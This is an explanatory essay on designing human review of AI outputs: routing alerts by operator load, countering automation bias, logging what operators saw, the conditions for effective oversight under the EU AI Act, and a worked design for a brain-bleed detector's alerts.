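The order in which a person should answer agents' questions depends on all the questions waiting, so ranking each one separately doesn't give the best order. In 864 simulated cases, a method that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other cut total costs by 18–31% on average compared with three common rules. The model assumes that every human answer is correct, so it leaves out the risk that a person with a long queue will stop reading the questions.

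### Routing reviews by the operator's load

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes adjusting alerts to how busy the operator is. Its example is a submarine technician who tracks nearby vessels and watches for cyberattacks. The system would estimate the technician's load from data the submarine already records. For example, more than 15 nearby vessels or at least three manoeuvres in an hour would count as high load.

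When workload is high, the system would handle more of the minor alerts itself. It might show the technician only the most doubtful step of an analysis, or send a difficult case to a team on shore if communications allow.

The system could hide alerts at the worst moments, so Conklin and colleagues estimate the risk of an attack separately and lower the threshold for showing alerts when the submarine is connected to outside networks. They also require a log of everything the system hides, and occasional compulsory reviews to keep the technician in practice. None of this has been tested with real operators, and they acknowledge that their load estimate might not predict how well people review alerts.

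Organizations should decide in advance who is responsible for hidden alerts. It should be whoever approved the routing rules, because a technician can't fairly be held responsible for an alert that the system withheld.

### Judging first and slowing down

An operator who sees the AI's answer first may find it hard to form an independent opinion. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. The sample is small, however, and AI Frontiers reported that experience does not reliably protect people from an AI's mistakes.

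Hiding the AI's result until the operator has decided avoids this problem. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at 12 German breast-screening sites. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the system displayed an alert prompting the radiologist to look again.

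Among 260,739 women screened with the AI, the radiologists saw this alert for 2,233. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. Each mammogram had two readers, so the other radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway.

The median reading time was 99 seconds for mammograms with this kind of alert and 30 seconds for those the AI had not classified. If each alert added the difference, the alerts added about 43 hours of reading in total, or 13 minutes per cancer. The added time was small because the extra step applied to fewer than one woman in 100. A compulsory pause on every mammogram would add far more.

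The same system labelled 59% of these women's mammograms "normal" before anyone read them, and radiologists spent a median of only 16 seconds on mammograms with that label. Those mammograms may have been easier to read, or the label may have made radiologists less careful.

Other designs make people answer a question before they can accept the AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify a plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Participants thought it was more helpful to consider what would happen if a step changed. Combining the two exercises seemed ineffective or even harmful. Designers therefore shouldn't choose questions based on which ones users prefer,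 or assume that asking more of them will make people more careful.

These steps don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-person experiment in which three of the steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Committing to an answer first can also make people stubborn. In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people with the least confidence in their first answer adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for the most confident. The experiment used visual puzzles that people working alone mostly got wrong, so some of that confidence was probably misplaced.

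### Records of what the operator saw

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agents pause before consequential actions and continue only after an explicit, recorded decision. To be useful to an investigator, the record should include the decision, what was on the operator's screen and how long it was there.

Such a record can both protect and incriminate an operator. Logs from the Tempe crash showed that the car gave no alert until a fifth of a second before impact, and that the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking away from the road.

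Records can also help show whether reviewers actually check what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. It also suggests planting incorrect proposals, which the system would block before they could do harm.

A quick response to an alert doesn't prove carelessness. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge a pop-up about sinusitis treatment, yet the share of patients who got the best prescription rose from 7% to 30%. An override doesn't prove that someone was tired or careless either. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that the alert may have been a duplicate or the patient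 a known exception.

Blanchard and colleagues observe that courts have punished lawyers for filing AI-generated citations to nonexistent cases, treating this as a failure to verify. A record of what someone checked could therefore be a better defence than a general warning that the AI makes mistakes. But Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) warn in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people who must file a report after each override may avoid overriding the AI even when it would be justified. A manager can reduce that pressure by reviewing a sample of all decisions, including those where the operator agreed with the AI.

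### What effective oversight requires

Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight is effective only if the person overseeing the system can change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, can control their own attention and actions, and wants to reduce the risk. Lack of time can undermine the first two conditions. An operator with two seconds to respond to a warning may not understand it, or may understand it too late to act.

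A stop button that doesn't work gives the operator no power, just as the choices in the delivery drone experiment gave none because they couldn't save the drone. Reviewers' motives can also be a problem, so *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody review an AI's output if they benefit from its approval. It also recommends that reviewers rotate between tasks to limit fatigue.

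Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers several of these conditions. Providers of high-risk systems must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output automatically or too much. Sterz and colleagues think this last requirement fits awkwardly with the others, since automation bias is only one of many psychological problems that affect oversight.

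Awareness of automation bias is also a weak remedy, judging by the poor results of general warnings. The article's list doesn't include how many alerts a person can handle or how long each check takes. A provider could therefore put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual and still sell a system that produces more alerts than anyone can read. The courts would have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight under the Act.

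### A worked design for a brain-bleed detector

Suppose the American veterans' teleradiology service changed its detector to raise alarms only after the radiologist had drafted a report. The detector raised 5,656 alarms in 14 months. Those about bleeds the radiologist had already found would disappear, leaving about 4,460 cases where the detector and the radiologist disagreed.

The tool could interrupt only for the highest-scoring of these and send the rest to a second radiologist as an hourly list. The table assumes that scores follow the same bell curves as in the baggage example, and that the threshold for interruptions is higher, so that 2% of scans without a bleed trigger one. It also assumes that radiologists miss 32 bleeds on first reading in 14 months, that the tool finds those as reliably as it finds other bleeds, and that each check takes one minute.

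| | Interruptions | Hourly list |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts in 14 months | about 1,150 | about 3,300 |
| Alerts per day, across the service | 3 | 8 |
| Missed bleeds found | 17 | 7 |
| Hours of checking | 19 | 55 |
| Hours of checking per bleed found | 1 | 8 |

The remaining eight bleeds would get no alert. The other design choices follow from the evidence above:

| Choice | Effect it addresses | What it sacrifices |
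|---|---|---|
| Hide the AI's result until the radiologist drafts a report | False marks can't influence the first reading, and there is a record of an independent opinion | The tool can't move urgent scans up the queue without hinting at its result |
| Interrupt only for high scores | Fewer interruptions | Seven bleeds wait up to an hour for the second radiologist |
| Mark the suspicious area instead of showing a percentage | Quicker checks | The mark may distract from a bleed elsewhere |
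| Log the draft, the alert and the final report, with times | Investigators can see what the radiologist knew | The log also shows when a radiologist dismissed a correct alert |
| Review a sample of decisions instead of requiring a reason for every override | Less paperwork, and less pressure to agree with the AI | Less detail about any one case in court |
| Tell radiologists about bleeds that they and the tool missed | They learn when to doubt the tool's silence | Staff must follow up patients' later scans |

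The greatest risk is to adoption. Only about one interruption in 68 would be correct, and the radiologists already disliked a tool whose alarms were right one time in five. The service would need to explain to them that the tool no longer gets credit for bleeds they have already found, and report how many missed bleeds it has caught. The service should also time some checks before starting. If each check took three minutes, the hourly list would take about 24 hours of work for every bleed it found, and the service might reasonably decide to do without the list.
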